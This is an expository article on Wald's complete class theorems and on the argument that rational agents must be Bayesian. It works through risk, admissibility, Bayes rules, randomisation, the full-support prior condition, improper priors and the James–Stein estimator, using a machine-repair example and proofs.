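# Complete class theorems and the claim that rational agents must be Bayesian

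## Decision rules, risk and dominance

A complete class theorem is a result in statistical decision theory, the branch of statistics that treats the handling of data as a choice among actions whose losses depend on facts the chooser does not know. Abraham Wald (1902–1950), a Hungarian-born mathematician at Columbia University, proved the first general theorems of this kind in the 1940s. He showed that, under certain conditions, if no other method outdoes a given method of turning data into actions, then that method is the best available under some assignment of probabilities to the unknown facts.

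Statisticians, philosophers and writers on AI safety argue from this that rational agents are Bayesian, and that a capable enough AI will be too. A rational agent, they say, would not keep using a method if another did at least as well whatever the facts and better for some of them, so its method must be one that nothing outdoes. Such a method, they continue, is the best one for some starting probabilities, and being Bayesian means choosing what is best by one's probabilities. How much of this follows depends on what "outdoes", "best" and "starting probabilities" mean. One small example can illustrate all the definitions.

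### A machine that may be faulty

An operator has a machine that is either sound or faulty. These are the two *states*, or ways the world might be. The state is fixed before she acts and unknown to her. She can listen to the machine, which makes a noise with probability 0.2 if it is sound and 0.8 if it is faulty. What she hears, noise or quiet, is the *observation*, and the probability of an observation given a state is its *likelihood*. She then takes one of two *actions*, running the machine or repairing it. The *loss* is a number for how bad an action is in a given state. Running has a loss of 0 if the machine is sound and 10 if it is faulty, and repairing has a loss of 2 in either state.

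A *decision rule* is a function from what she observes to what she does. With two observations and two actions there are four of them: always run, always repair, repair on noise (and run on quiet), repair on quiet (and run on noise). The *risk* of a rule in a state is its expected loss there, averaged over the observations that the state can produce. In symbols, for a rule δ and a state θ,

R(θ, δ) = Σₓ P(x | θ) · L(θ, δ(x)),

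where x runs over the observations and L is the loss. Take repair on noise. If the machine is sound, it gives a noise one time in five and the operator pays for a needless repair, so the risk is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.4. If it is faulty, she repairs it four times in five and runs a broken machine otherwise: 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 10 = 3.6. The pair (0.4, 3.6) is the rule's *risk vector*, with one entry per state.

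| Rule | Risk if sound | Risk if faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Always run | 0 | 10 |
| Always repair | 2 | 2 |
| Repair on noise | 0.4 | 3.6 |
| Repair on quiet | 1.6 | 8.4 |

No entry in this table depends on how likely the machine is to be faulty. The 0.2 and 0.8 describe how sound and faulty machines behave, and the operator could use them without any opinion about which kind she has.

One rule *dominates* another when its risk is no higher in any state and lower in at least one. Repair on noise dominates repair on quiet because its risk is 0.4 rather than 1.6 in one state and 3.6 rather than 8.4 in the other. Repair on quiet has the higher risks because it uses the evidence backwards. A rule that no available rule dominates is *admissible*. Always run is admissible, although it looks reckless, because its risk is 0 when the machine is sound, and any rule that sometimes repairs has a higher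 risk in that state.

Comparing rules by dominance assumes that only their risks matter. Wald thought this reasonable. Rougier (2017), in a chapter of Bristol lecture notes titled *Statistical Decision Theory*, adds the condition that the two rules take about the same effort to compute.

A *randomised rule* uses chance to pick the action. The operator might toss a fair coin, run the machine on heads and repair it on tails. Her risk is then the average of the risks of always run and always repair, (1, 6), and repair on noise dominates that too. With the coin she repairs the machine half the time in either state, whereas with repair on noise she repairs it 20% of the time when it is sound and 80% when it is faulty. A coin toss between repair on noise and repair on quiet also has risk (1, 6). The theory treats rules with the same risk vector as equivalent, even if they choose actions in different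 ways.

Randomised rules still matter. Rougier points out that a randomised rule can dominate a rule that no deterministic rule dominates. Suppose the operator has a third action, a quick patch, with a loss of 1.3 on a sound machine and 3 on a faulty one. Always patching has the risk vector (1.3, 3), and none of the other eight deterministic rules that three actions allow dominates it. A coin toss between always repairing and repairing on noise does, with risk vector (1.2, 2.8). Whether a rule is admissible therefore depends on which other rules are allowed, and the theorems assume that randomised rules are.

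For most pairs of rules, neither dominates the other. Even an admissible rule need not dominate an inadmissible one. Always run is admissible and repair on quiet is not, but repair on quiet has the lower risk when the machine is faulty, 8.4 against 10. If a rule is inadmissible, a better one exists, but Rougier notes that a statistician who does not know what the better rule is can defend continuing to use the old one, though he advises against trying this argument on a client.

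Wald's *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950) gives an example closer to ordinary statistics. A statistician takes nine readings from a normal distribution with variance 1 and an unknown mean, and must decide whether the mean is below zero. She can base her decision on the average of the readings or on their median. The loss is 1 for a wrong answer, unless the true mean is so close to zero that either answer is acceptable. The two rules have equal risk in that range, and the average has lower risk everywhere outside it, so the average dominates the median.

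### Priors, Bayes rules and complete classes

A *prior* is a probability distribution over the states, held before observing anything. A *Bayes rule* for that prior is a rule that minimizes the average of the entries in its risk vector, weighted by the prior. If the operator puts the probability of a fault at 0.1, always run averages 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 10 = 1, always repair 2, repair on noise 0.72 and repair on quiet 2.28, so repair on noise is the Bayes rule. If she puts it at 0.6, the Bayes rule is always repair, which averages 2 against 2.32 for repair on noise.

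The name is easily confused with Bayes' theorem, which is a formula for revising probabilities in light of evidence. The two are connected by a result that Rougier calls astounding, which is that the operator need not compare whole rules. She can wait for the observation, revise her prior by Bayes' theorem, and take the action with the lowest expected loss under the revised probabilities. With a prior of 0.1 for a fault, the overall probability of a noise is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26, and 0.08 of that is due to faulty machines, so a noise raises the probability of a fault to about 0.31. Running now has an expected loss of about 3.1, so she repairs. After quiet, the probability of a fault falls to about 0.03 and running has an expected loss of about 0.27, so she runs. These choices follow the rule of repairing on noise, which is the same rule that averaging selected.

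A *complete class* is a set of rules such that every rule outside it is dominated by some rule inside it. The term is unrelated to "complete preferences", a condition on an agent's likes and dislikes. Among the four deterministic rules, the first three in the table form a complete class, because one of them dominates the fourth, repair on quiet. They are no longer a complete class if the operator can randomize. Tossing a fair coin to choose between always run and repair on noise gives (0.2, 6.8), which none of the three dominates, so a complete class must also include some mixtures.

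The set of all rules is trivially complete, so only small complete classes are of interest. Every complete class contains all the admissible rules, because any rule outside it is dominated. Wald showed that if there is a smallest complete class, one that would stop being complete if any rule were removed, it consists of exactly the admissible rules. A smallest complete class does not always exist. If the operator could buy a repair at any price above 2 but not at 2 itself, every rule that uses repair would be dominated by the same rule with a cheaper repair, and this series of improvements would never reach an admissible rule.

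In these terms, Wald's result is that the Bayes rules for all possible priors form a complete class. His first general version, in *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions* (1947), was slightly weaker. It proved that for any rule outside the class, there is a Bayes rule whose risk is no higher in any state, so the two rules may have equal risk in every state. The lecture notes *The main theorems of decision theory* call a class with this weaker property essentially complete, since it need only contain a rule "as good as" any rule outside it, rather than a "better" one.

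### Where the framework came from

Before Wald, statistics had one theory for testing hypotheses and others for estimating quantities, and nearly all of them assumed that the investigator gathers the data all at once. In a 1939 paper, Wald outlined a common theory for any set of possible decisions, with a loss (which he called a weight function) and a risk. It included the older theories as special cases. If the operator only judges whether the machine is sound, with a loss of 1 for a wrong verdict, and calls it faulty when she hears a noise, her risk vector is (0.2, 0.2). The first number is the chance of a false alarm and the second is the chance of missing a fault. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson had made these two error rates central to hypothesis testing.

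In 1945 Wald recognised that a decision problem has the form of a two-person game of the kind John von Neumann had analysed. Nature picks the state and the experimenter picks the rule, neither knowing the other's choice, and the experimenter loses an amount equal to the risk. A prior corresponds to a randomised strategy for Nature. Wald conceded that Nature can hardly be said to want the experimenter to lose, but he thought it perhaps not unreasonable to act as if it did. A cautious player chooses the *minimax rule*, the rule with the smallest worst risk over all states. In the machine example, the minimax rule is "always repair", whose worst risk is 2.

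Erich Lehmann introduced the idea of a complete class and found the first one, for a particular kind of hypothesis test. Wald's general results followed within a few years. After the 1947 paper, *Statistical Decision Functions* (Wald, 1949), a journal article, rebuilt the theory on considerably weaker conditions, because many standard statistical problems did not meet the earlier ones. Wald's 1950 book of the same title widened the notion of a rule to cover which observations to make and when to stop making them, and included the cost of observations in the risk. *Characterization of the Minimal Complete Class of Decision Functions* (Wald and Wolfowitz, 1951) dealt with the case of finitely many distributions and decisions.

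Wald used priors as a mathematical device. In many statistical problems, he wrote, "the existence of an a priori distribution cannot be postulated", and where one does exist, the experimenter usually does not know it and so cannot work out the Bayes rule. He said he discussed Bayes rules mainly because they enter into some of the basic results. The encyclopedia entry *Statistics, Foundations of* accordingly places his conception of statistics with the frequentist school, which interprets probability as long-run frequency and has little use for priors that are not based on frequencies.

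Bayesian statisticians took the theorem up anyway, since it seemed to show that their opponents' own standard led to Bayes rules. Christian Robert's textbook *The Bayesian Choice* mentions decision-theoretic foundations in its subtitle. Rougier says that choosing a Bayes rule for a prior that leaves out no state avoids inadmissible rules. He adds that Bayes rules respect the likelihood principle, under which data bear on an unknown only through the likelihoods of what was actually observed, and he counts it in favour of admissible rules that they inherit this property.

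The physicist E. T. Jaynes's position is less straightforward than his reputation as a champion of Bayesian methods suggests. In *Probability Theory*, a draft of the book published after his death, Jaynes (1996) calls the superiority of Bayesian methods a demonstrated fact and cites "proven theorems" for it. But the theorems he credits in the preface are those of Richard Cox, who derived the rules of probability from requirements of consistency. Jaynes discusses Wald's theory in its own section of a historical chapter, and one of that chapter's closing comments is headed "Decision Theory is not Fundamental".

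Bayesians did not accept everything in Wald's theory either. Savage, who did more than most to found probability on personal preference, lists minimax rules among the "ill-founded frequentistic devices" in *Foundations of Statistics* (1972). Frequentists can also use the theorem without becoming Bayesian. Rougier gives the example of a frequentist who reports the set of parameter values under which the data have a high enough likelihood. She can point out that a uniform prior, which favours no value over another, justifies her method as admissible for a suitable loss, without believing in that prior herself. Lucien Le Cam, a decision theorist in Wald's line, was warier still, and in *A Note on Metastatistics* (2016 reprint) he suggested that statisticians keep the Bayes approach for cases in which they understand what it assumes and implies.

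Wald's framework is still used in much the same form. In *On Experiments*, van Rooyen (2025) studies scientific experiments by setting a decision maker against Nature, with losses, decision rules and a risk for each state. He assumes that the decision maker expresses uncertainty as a probability distribution, rather than deriving the prior from admissibility, and calls the choice of distribution the key question.

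## Wald's theorem when there are finitely many states

When there are finitely many states, a risk vector is a finite list of numbers, and Wald's theorem becomes a fact about shapes that one can draw on paper. Suppose that every available rule has a finite risk in every state, and that the agent may choose between available rules by chance. Then:

1. Every admissible rule is a Bayes rule for some prior.
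2. Every Bayes rule for a *full-support* prior, one that gives every state a positive probability, is admissible.

The first part is harder to prove, because it derives probabilities over states from a comparison that uses none. The second has a two-line proof. The two parts are not quite converses, since the prior in the first may give some states probability zero. Whether the prior can always be chosen to avoid this depends on how many actions there are, and more than one author has got this wrong.

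### The shape of the risk set

Each rule in the machine example corresponds to a point whose horizontal coordinate is its risk if the machine is sound and whose vertical coordinate is its risk if the machine is faulty. The four deterministic rules are at (0, 10), (2, 2), (0.4, 3.6) and (1.6, 8.4). Choosing between two rules by chance averages their risks, so the mixture's point lies on the line segment between theirs. Randomising therefore makes the risk set *convex*, meaning that it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. Here it is a parallelogram with the four rules at its corners.

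A rule dominates another rule with risk vector r exactly when its own risk vector x differs from r and satisfies xⱼ ≤ rⱼ for every state j. With two states, the points satisfying these inequalities form a quadrant that extends down and to the left from its corner at r. So a rule is admissible if and only if its own risk vector is the only point of the risk set in the corresponding region. In the machine example, the admissible rules are those on the two lower-left sides of the parallelogram. One side joins always run to repair on noise, and the other joins repair on noise to always repair. Repair on quiet is the corner furthest from both sides.

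### From the boundary to a prior

Take an admissible rule with risk vector r. The risk set is convex, the quadrant remains convex when its corner is removed, and the two no longer overlap. The separating hyperplane theorem now applies: if two convex sets do not overlap, some hyperplane (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three) has one set on each side, though either set may touch it. A hyperplane consists of the points where a weighted sum a₁x₁ + … + aₖxₖ, or a·x for short, has some fixed value. The list of weights a is its *normal vector*, which points at right angles to it. So there are weights, not all zero, such that

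a·x ≤ a·s for every x in the quadrant and every s in the risk set.

The inequality also holds at the corner, x = r, because the quadrant has other points arbitrarily close to r. So a·r ≤ a·s for every s, which means no available rule has a smaller weighted sum of risks than the admissible one.

It remains to check that the weights can serve as probabilities. Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi (2021), in *Aggregation of Pareto Optimal Models*, rule out negative weights with the following argument. Suppose the weight on state j were negative. Lower the risk in state j by some amount t and leave the other risks alone. The new point is in the quadrant, but its weighted sum is higher than that of r by t|aⱼ|. That contradicts the inequality above with s = r. So no weight is negative, and since they are not all zero their sum is positive. Divide each weight by the sum:

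πⱼ = aⱼ / (a₁ + … + aₖ).

These numbers are non-negative and add up to 1, so they form a prior π. Dividing the weights by a positive constant does not change which rule has the smallest weighted sum, and that sum is now the average risk under π. The admissible rule minimises this average risk, so it is a Bayes rule for π.

The prior thus comes from the slope of the boundary. Moving along the boundary lowers the risk in one state only by raising it in another, and the prior weights the states so that these changes cancel for small moves. This does not settle whether the weights are also beliefs.

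The proof did not need the risk set to include its edges, but this matters for the further claim that the Bayes rules form a complete class, because then every dominated rule needs a Bayes rule that dominates it. If there are finitely many observations and actions, the risk set has finitely many corners and includes its edges. Given a dominated rule, consider the available risk vectors that are no worse than its own in any state, and pick one with the smallest total. No rule can dominate this one, because its risk vector would also be in that group and have a smaller total. The chosen rule is therefore admissible, hence Bayes, and it dominates the original rule. *Bayes with No Shame* (Polson and Zantedeschi, 2026) relaxes the condition to require only that the risk set include its edges after one adds every vector that is worse than an available one.

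They also restrict this argument to finite risks, and give an example where the restriction matters. Someone watches n flips of a coin and uses the observed frequency of heads as the probability that the next flip is heads. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. If the first n flips are all tails, the predictor gives heads a probability of zero, and the loss is infinite if heads comes up. This can happen with any coin that sometimes lands each way, so the predictor's risk is infinite for every such coin. Adding half a head and half a tail to the count keeps the risk finite for these coins, and the resulting predictor dominates the original. The hyperplane argument cannot be applied to the original predictor because its infinite risk cannot be plotted as a point in the drawing.

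### The priors behind each rule for the machine

In the machine example, the slopes give the priors. Moving from "always run" to "repair on noise" raises the risk for a sound machine by 0.4 and lowers it for a faulty one by 6.4. These changes balance when a sound machine is 16 times as probable as a faulty one, which means P(faulty) = 1/17. Moving from "repair on noise" to "always repair" raises the risk for a sound machine by 1.6 and lowers it for a faulty one by 1.6, so the changes balance when P(faulty) = 1/2.

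| P(faulty) | Bayes rule |
|---|---|
| At most 1/17 | Always run |
| From 1/17 to 1/2 | Repair on noise |
| At least 1/2 | Always repair |

When the prior probability of a fault is 1/17, always run and repair on noise have the same average risk, about 0.59, and so does every mixture of the two. The coin toss between them, with risk vector (0.2, 6.8), is admissible, and 1/17 is the only prior probability that makes it optimal. Repair on noise is at a corner of the risk set, where many lines can touch the set without cutting it. It is therefore optimal for every prior probability from 1/17 to 1/2, so an operator's use of this rule doesn't determine which of those priors she holds.

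Priors in this range can rank the other rules differently. Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi treat a prior as a ranking of all the rules, from lowest average risk to highest. When P(faulty) is 0.1, "always run" ranks above "always repair". When it is 0.4, "always run" ranks below, because its average risk is 4 and that of "always repair" is 2. "Repair on noise" comes first in both rankings, so we cannot tell from the operator's use of it how she would rank the other two.

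### Why minimising average risk amounts to updating

A Bayes rule minimises an average over everything that might happen, before the agent observes anything. To see that this is the same as revising the prior and then choosing, write out the average risk of a rule δ and change the order of the sums:

Σ_θ π(θ) Σₓ P(x | θ) L(θ, δ(x)) = Σₓ [ Σ_θ π(θ) P(x | θ) L(θ, δ(x)) ].

The bracket for an observation x depends on the rule only through δ(x), the action it prescribes after x. Provided that the choice after one observation does not restrict the choice after another, the agent minimises the total by minimising each bracket separately. Now let P(x) be the overall probability of x, Σ_θ π(θ) P(x | θ). Where this is positive, Bayes' theorem gives π(θ) P(x | θ) = P(x) · π(θ | x), where π(θ | x) is the revised, or *posterior*, probability of θ. The bracket is then

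P(x) · Σ_θ π(θ | x) L(θ, δ(x)),

which is P(x) times the expected loss under the posterior. Multiplying by a positive number does not change which action is best. So a rule is a Bayes rule for π exactly when, after every observation of positive probability, it chooses an action with the lowest posterior expected loss. If P(x) is zero, the bracket is zero whatever the action, and the rule may prescribe anything at all after x.

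Any admissible rule therefore makes the same choices as someone who starts with some prior and updates it by Bayes' theorem, except perhaps after observations that have probability zero under that prior. This means that Wald's theorem doesn't require updating as a separate assumption.

Repair on quiet tells the operator to repair the machine after quiet and run it after noise. Each choice is best under some priors, but no prior makes both best. Running the machine has an expected loss of 10 times the probability of a fault, and repairing has a loss of 2, so repairing is best when that probability is at least 0.2, or odds of at least 1/4. Quiet is a quarter as likely from a faulty machine as from a sound one, so it divides the odds of a fault by 4, and repairing after quiet is best only if the prior odds were at least 1. Noise multiplies the odds by 4, so running the machine after noise is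 best only if the prior odds were at most 1/16.

### Why randomised rules are needed

Without randomisation, the risk set of the machine example would be four separate points. It would not be convex, and the separating hyperplane theorem would not apply to it. The first part of Wald's theorem is then false, as an example by Abram Demski, who writes about decision theory for AI safety, makes clear. Demski (2018), in *Complete Class*, considers an agent with no observations that must choose among options with a known worth in each of two states. Here higher numbers are better:

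| Option | Worth in state 1 | Worth in state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 1 | 10 |
| Third | 10 | 1 |

Neither of the other options dominates the first, since each is worth less than 2 in one of the states. If state 1 has probability q, the second option is worth 10 − 9q on average and the third 1 + 9q, and the larger of these is never below 5.5. So for an agent that cannot randomise, the first option is undominated, but no Bayesian would choose it under any prior.

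Once the agent can randomise, the first option is no longer admissible. Tossing a fair coin to choose between the second and third is worth 5.5 in either state, so it dominates the first. Any other mixture that takes the second with probability from 1/9 to 8/9 also dominates it.

But 5.5 is only the expected worth of the coin toss. An agent that tosses the coin gets either 10 or 1, so half the time it does worse than the 2 it could have had for certain. To agree that the coin toss is better, it must already care only about expected worth when the chances are known. Demski acknowledges that using mixtures brings probabilities into an argument meant to justify them, and calls this assumption much more central than the assumption of likelihoods. Relying on mixtures affects how much the theorem can prove about an agent that has no views about probability.

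### When the two directions meet

The second part of the theorem has a short proof. Suppose a rule is Bayes for a full-support prior and another rule dominates it. The dominating rule has lower risk in at least one state and no higher risk in any other. Since the prior gives every state positive probability, the dominating rule also has lower average risk under that prior. This is impossible, because a Bayes rule minimises average risk.

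The proof fails if the prior gives some state zero probability. Suppose the operator can also scrap the machine, with a loss of 2 if it is faulty and 5 if it is sound. Always repairing, at (2, 2), dominates always scrapping, at (5, 2). But if she is certain of a fault, the two have the same average risk, and always scrapping is a Bayes rule for her prior. A Bayes rule can be dominated only if another rule has the same average risk. Duanmu, Roy and Schrittesser (2021) note in *Admissibility is Bayes optimality with infinitesimals* that a rule that is the only Bayes rule for some prior is always admissible. Any rule that dominated it would have an average risk at least as low, and so would be a second Bayes rule for that prior.

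So a rule can be Bayes for some prior and still be dominated. Requiring a full-support prior, which forum posts call "non-dogmatic", excludes the dominated rules but also some admissible ones. Demski's post originally stated that a rule is admissible if and only if it is Bayes for a full-support prior, and a commenter replied with a counterexample. Here is the counterexample, with the losses matched to the right outcomes.

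A forecaster must state a probability p that a coin will land heads. The loss is the squared error, (1 − p)² if the coin lands heads and p² if it lands tails. Always saying 0 is admissible, because its loss is 0 if the coin lands tails, while every other forecast or mixture of forecasts has a positive loss in that state. If heads has prior probability q, the expected loss q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² is smallest at p = q. Saying 0 is therefore optimal only if q = 0, which means the prior gives tails probability 1.

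The commenter also found the gap in the proof. The separating hyperplane may be parallel to one of the axes, in which case one of the weights is zero. *Separating Hyperplane Theorems* (Border 2016) gives a simple example in the plane. One set is everything below the horizontal axis plus the left half of the axis, and the other is everything above it plus the right half, with the origin in neither. Both sets are convex and they do not overlap, but the only line that separates them is the axis, whose normal vector has a zero in the horizontal direction. Demski conceded that the theorem "only gives us ≤" where he had assumed <, and changed the statement to "some prior", although the post still contains one line claiming a non-dogmatic prior. He suspected that the original version was true for finitely many actions, but did not know how to prove it.

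With finitely many states, observations and actions, the admissible rules are exactly the Bayes rules for full-support priors. To see why every admissible rule is Bayes for such a prior, take an admissible risk vector r and consider all the directions in which one can move from r while staying in the risk set. Since the risk set has finitely many corners, these directions form a wedge that has flat sides and includes them. The wedge contains no direction of pure improvement, meaning one that lowers the risk in some state and raises it in none. Some hyperplane through r therefore has the whole wedge on one side, or touching it, and every direction of pure improvement strictly on the other. This hyperplane gives each state a weight, and no direction in the wedge lowers the weighted sum of the risks, so r minimizes that sum over the risk set. For every state j, lowering the risk in j alone is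 a pure improvement, so it must strictly lower the weighted sum, which means that the weight on j is positive.

The forecaster's risk set has a curved edge, and there the wedge does not include its sides. Moving from a forecast of 0 to a small p raises the loss by p² if the coin lands tails and lowers it by 2p − p² if it lands heads. The reduction is 19 times the increase at p = 0.1 and 199 times at p = 0.01. This ratio grows without limit as p shrinks, so any positive probability of heads makes some small positive forecast better than 0. In the machine example, always run resembles the forecast of 0, since it is the best rule for a sound machine and a bad one for a faulty machine. But switching to another rule there lowers the expected loss on a faulty machine by at most 16 times as much as it raises the expected loss on a sound one. An operator who puts the probability of a fault below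 1/17 can therefore keep always run without being certain that the machine is sound. If the forecaster had to use whole percentages, the largest ratio would be 199, and a forecast of 0 would be optimal for any probability of heads up to half a percent.

Lecture notes are not always careful about this condition. Shaw (2019), in *Statistical Inference*, states the full-support version for finitely many states and observations without limiting the actions, and applies it to estimation with squared error. The forecaster has two states and no data, so he meets both of Shaw's conditions and is a counterexample. Rougier requires finitely many actions, so his statement is correct, but his argument that the weights are positive is incomplete. He argues that the slightest reduction in any one risk would take an admissible rule's risk vector outside the risk set. That is also true of the forecaster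 who says 0, yet one of his weights is zero. Forum summaries that use the non-dogmatic version are right only if they limit the actions too.

### Closing the gap for a continuum of actions

In 1953 Kenneth Arrow, Edward Barankin and David Blackwell proved a theorem that covers the curved case approximately. In terms of decision rules, the theorem is that every admissible risk vector is a limit of risk vectors that are optimal for full-support priors. For instance, the forecast of 0 is the limit of the forecasts 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, each of which is optimal for someone who gives heads that probability. In *Characterizing Pareto Optima*, Che, Kim and colleagues (2020) explain the theorem in economic terms, with people in place of states, utilities in place of losses and welfare weights in place of the prior. Admissibility then corresponds to Pareto optimality, which means that nobody can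 gain without someone else losing. Che and colleagues note that the finite case follows, because a risk set with flat sides has finitely many faces, the points that are optimal for full-support priors make up whole faces, and a finite collection of faces already includes its limits.

With three or more states, though, taking limits can let in dominated options. Che and colleagues describe a set of options that includes some worth (sin t, cos t, 0) in the three states, for small positive angles t. Each of these is optimal for some full-support prior that gives the third state very little probability. As t shrinks to zero, their worths approach (0, 1, 0). But the set also contains an option worth (0, 1, 1), which is as good in the first two states and better in the third.

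Their own result is that a point is admissible if and only if one can reach it by optimising in several rounds. Each round uses a new set of weights to choose among the points that tied for best in the round before, and the last set gives every state a positive weight. The number of rounds need not exceed the number of states. For the operator who is certain that her machine is faulty, always repairing and always scrapping tie in the first round. A second round with positive weight on every state eliminates scrapping, because scrapping is worse if the machine is sound. For the forecaster who is certain of tails, only the forecast of 0 remains after the first round, so there is no tie to break. An admissible agent may therefore be certain of something, as long as it breaks ties as if it were uncertain.

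Duanmu and colleagues get an exact result with a single prior by allowing infinitesimal probabilities, which are greater than zero but smaller than every positive real number. When the available rules include mixtures, a rule is admissible if and only if it is optimal for a prior that gives every state a positive, possibly infinitesimal, weight. Suppose the forecaster gives heads an infinitesimal probability ε. Forecasting 0 then has an expected loss of ε, and forecasting any real p > 0 has an expected loss of ε − 2pε + p², which is larger because p exceeds 2ε. A forecast of ε would have a smaller expected loss than 0, but the theorem compares only the available forecasts, which are real numbers.

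## Wald's theorem when there are infinitely many states

Many ordinary problems have infinitely many states, because a length, a temperature or the average effect of a drug can be any number in a range. Two steps of the finite proof can then fail. The first requires the risk set to include its lower edge, so that every dominated rule is dominated by an admissible one. The second divides the weights from the separating hyperplane by their sum to get probabilities, but with infinitely many states that sum can be infinite, or separating weights may not exist.

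The lower edge can be missing even when there is only one state. *On Extended Admissible Procedures and Their Nonstandard Bayes Risk* (Duanmu and Roy, 2016) gives the example of an agent that picks its own loss, any number above 0 and up to 1. The agent has no best rule because it could always pick a smaller loss. The lower edge is missing here because of the available actions, while the weights fail because there are infinitely many states. The standard example of the weights failing is estimating the mean of a normal distribution.

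### A rule that is optimal for no prior

Someone measures a quantity θ, which may be any real number, and gets a reading x that is normally distributed around θ with variance 1. She must estimate θ, and the loss is the squared error. The obvious rule is to report x, which has a risk of 1 in every state. (The average of several readings works the same way, with a smaller variance.)

Suppose her prior for θ is normal with mean 0 and variance k². The Bayes rule is then to report k²/(k²+1) times x, which pulls the reading towards 0. Its average risk is k²/(k²+1), which is 1/(k²+1) less than the average risk of reporting x. For k = 10 the difference is about 0.01, and it shrinks to zero as k grows.

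No prior closes the gap completely. Under squared error the Bayes rule reports the posterior mean, which for a normal reading is

E(θ | x) = x + f′(x)/f(x),

where f(x) is the overall density of the reading x under the prior. (Differentiating the normal density in x brings down a factor θ − x, and averaging that factor over the posterior gives the formula.) The posterior mean therefore equals x for every reading only if f is constant. A constant density on the whole line has an infinite total, so no prior can produce it.

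As k grows, the prior probability of any fixed interval tends to 0, so the priors do not converge to a probability distribution. But their shape becomes flat, giving equal weight to intervals of equal length. Weights like these, with an infinite total, are called an *improper prior*. Bayes' theorem still works on them formally. Multiplying the flat prior by the likelihood and rescaling gives a normal distribution with mean x. In 1963 Jerome Sacks called rules that are optimal in this formal sense *generalised Bayes*.

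### Conditions that restore the theorem

Wald's first remedy was to assume *compactness*. A set of real numbers is compact if it is bounded and contains every limit its members approach. According to Duanmu and Roy, his 1947 theorem assumes that the states form a compact set in ordinary space, the density varies continuously with the reading and the state, the loss varies continuously with the state, the actions are compact in a sense defined by the loss, and each prior has only one Bayes rule. Under these conditions, every Bayes rule is admissible, and the Bayes rules form an essentially complete class. The normal mean fails the first condition because it can be any real number.

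Duanmu and Roy use weaker assumptions. A rule is *extended admissible* if no other rule improves on it by at least some fixed positive amount in every state, so every admissible rule is extended admissible. They prove that if the set of states is compact and the risk of every rule is continuous in the state, the extended admissible rules are exactly the Bayes rules.

Duanmu and Roy also show why continuity matters. In their example, someone sees one flip of a coin and estimates its probability of heads under squared error loss. That probability can be any number above 0 and up to 1. Always estimating 0 is admissible, because any other rule does worse for some coins with a small probability of heads. But it is not a Bayes rule, because every coin in the set has a positive probability of heads, so the posterior mean after seeing heads is positive under every prior. Adding a state at 0 makes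 the set of states compact, but they assign that state a coin that always lands heads, so the risk is discontinuous there and the theorem does not apply.

In the other direction, "full support" needs a new definition, because a prior on a continuum can give every state probability zero. It now means that every neighbourhood of every state has positive probability. If risks are continuous, a rule that is never worse than another and is better in one state is also better in nearby states, so it has a lower average risk under such a prior. A Bayes rule for such a prior is therefore admissible, as Polson and Zantedeschi also prove for compact sets of states.

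For problems where the set of states is not compact, Wald turned in 1949 to rules that are nearly Bayes. A rule is *extended Bayes* if, for every ε > 0, there is a prior under which its average risk is within ε of the minimum for that prior. These rules form an essentially complete class if the set of rules is compact under a notion of convergence for which the risk of a limit is never above the limit of the risks. Wald also showed, under conditions that Le Cam extended in 1955, that every admissible rule belongs to a suitable closure of the Bayes rules, which consists of the Bayes rules and their limits. In a later version by Lawrence Brown, each admissible rule is the limit, for almost every observation, of Bayes rules whose priors give positive probability to only finitely many states. Brown assumes that all observations have positive density in every state, that the actions form a closed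 convex set, and that the loss is strictly convex in the action and grows without bound for distant actions. Squared error meets the conditions on the loss, and reporting x is a limit of this kind.

### Estimating several means at once

A limit of Bayes rules need not be admissible. Suppose there are d unrelated quantities, each measured once with variance 1, and the loss is the sum of the squared errors. Reporting the readings has risk d in every state. Under independent normal priors with variance k², its average risk is d/(k²+1) higher than that of the Bayes rule.

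If some other rule dominated reporting x, then by continuity it would be better by at least some fixed amount throughout a small ball of states. For large k the prior probability of that ball is roughly a constant divided by kᵈ, so the rule would lower the average risk by at least a constant over kᵈ. The reduction cannot exceed d/(k²+1), because the Bayes rule minimizes average risk. For d = 1 these two bounds contradict each other once k is large, so reporting x is admissible. Colin Blyth introduced this method in 1951. For d = 2 both bounds shrink like 1/k², so normal priors give no contradiction, but priors that taper off with the logarithm of the distance from zero do, and reporting x is again admissible.

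For three or more quantities the argument fails, and so does the conclusion. Charles Stein proved in 1956 that reporting x is inadmissible, and in 1961 Willard James and Stein gave a simple rule that dominates it:

δ(x) = (1 − (d − 2)/|x|²) x,

where |x|² is the sum of the squared readings. To find its risk, write the rule as x − g(x), with g(x) = (d − 2)x/|x|². The squared error is then |x − θ|² − 2(x − θ)·g(x) + |g(x)|². The first term averages d. Integration by parts turns the average of (x − θ)·g(x) into the average of the sum of the derivatives ∂gᵢ/∂xᵢ, which is (d − 2)²/|x|². The last term is also (d − 2)²/|x|². So the risk is

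d − (d − 2)² E[1/|x|²],

which is below d in every state. If all the true values are zero, E[1/|x|²] is 1/(d − 2) and the risk is 2. With ten quantities, the James–Stein rule therefore has a risk of 2 where reporting the readings has 10. The advantage shrinks when the true values are far from zero. If their squares add up to 100, the risk is about 9.4.

The result surprised statisticians because the quantities can be unrelated. The rule lowers the total error on average, but not the error of every estimate. If one true value is large and the other nine are zero, the estimate of the large one has a higher average error than the reading itself. The James–Stein rule is also inadmissible. When |x|² is below d − 2, it gives every estimate the opposite sign from its reading, and replacing those estimates with zero gives a rule that dominates it.

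Reporting x is generalised Bayes for the flat prior in every dimension, including those where it is inadmissible, so being optimal for an improper prior does not guarantee admissibility. With a different loss, this can happen even when there is only one unknown quantity. Suppose an agent with the flat prior sees x and can bet at even odds that θ is further from zero than x is. Its posterior is symmetric around x, so it gives this a probability above one half and always bets. But in any state θ, the probability that x is further from zero than θ is also above one half, so the agent loses on average in every state, and never betting dominates its rule. With a proper prior, these two probabilities could not both always exceed one half, because averaging the first over x and the second over θ would make two mutually exclusive events each more likely than not.

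### Which improper priors are safe

Duanmu and Roy cite a 1978 theorem of James Berger and C. Srinivasan that covers a broad class of models, including this one. By this theorem, every admissible rule is generalised Bayes for losses like squared error. So we can limit the search for admissible rules to those that come from priors, proper or improper, but we still need a test for which priors give admissible rules.

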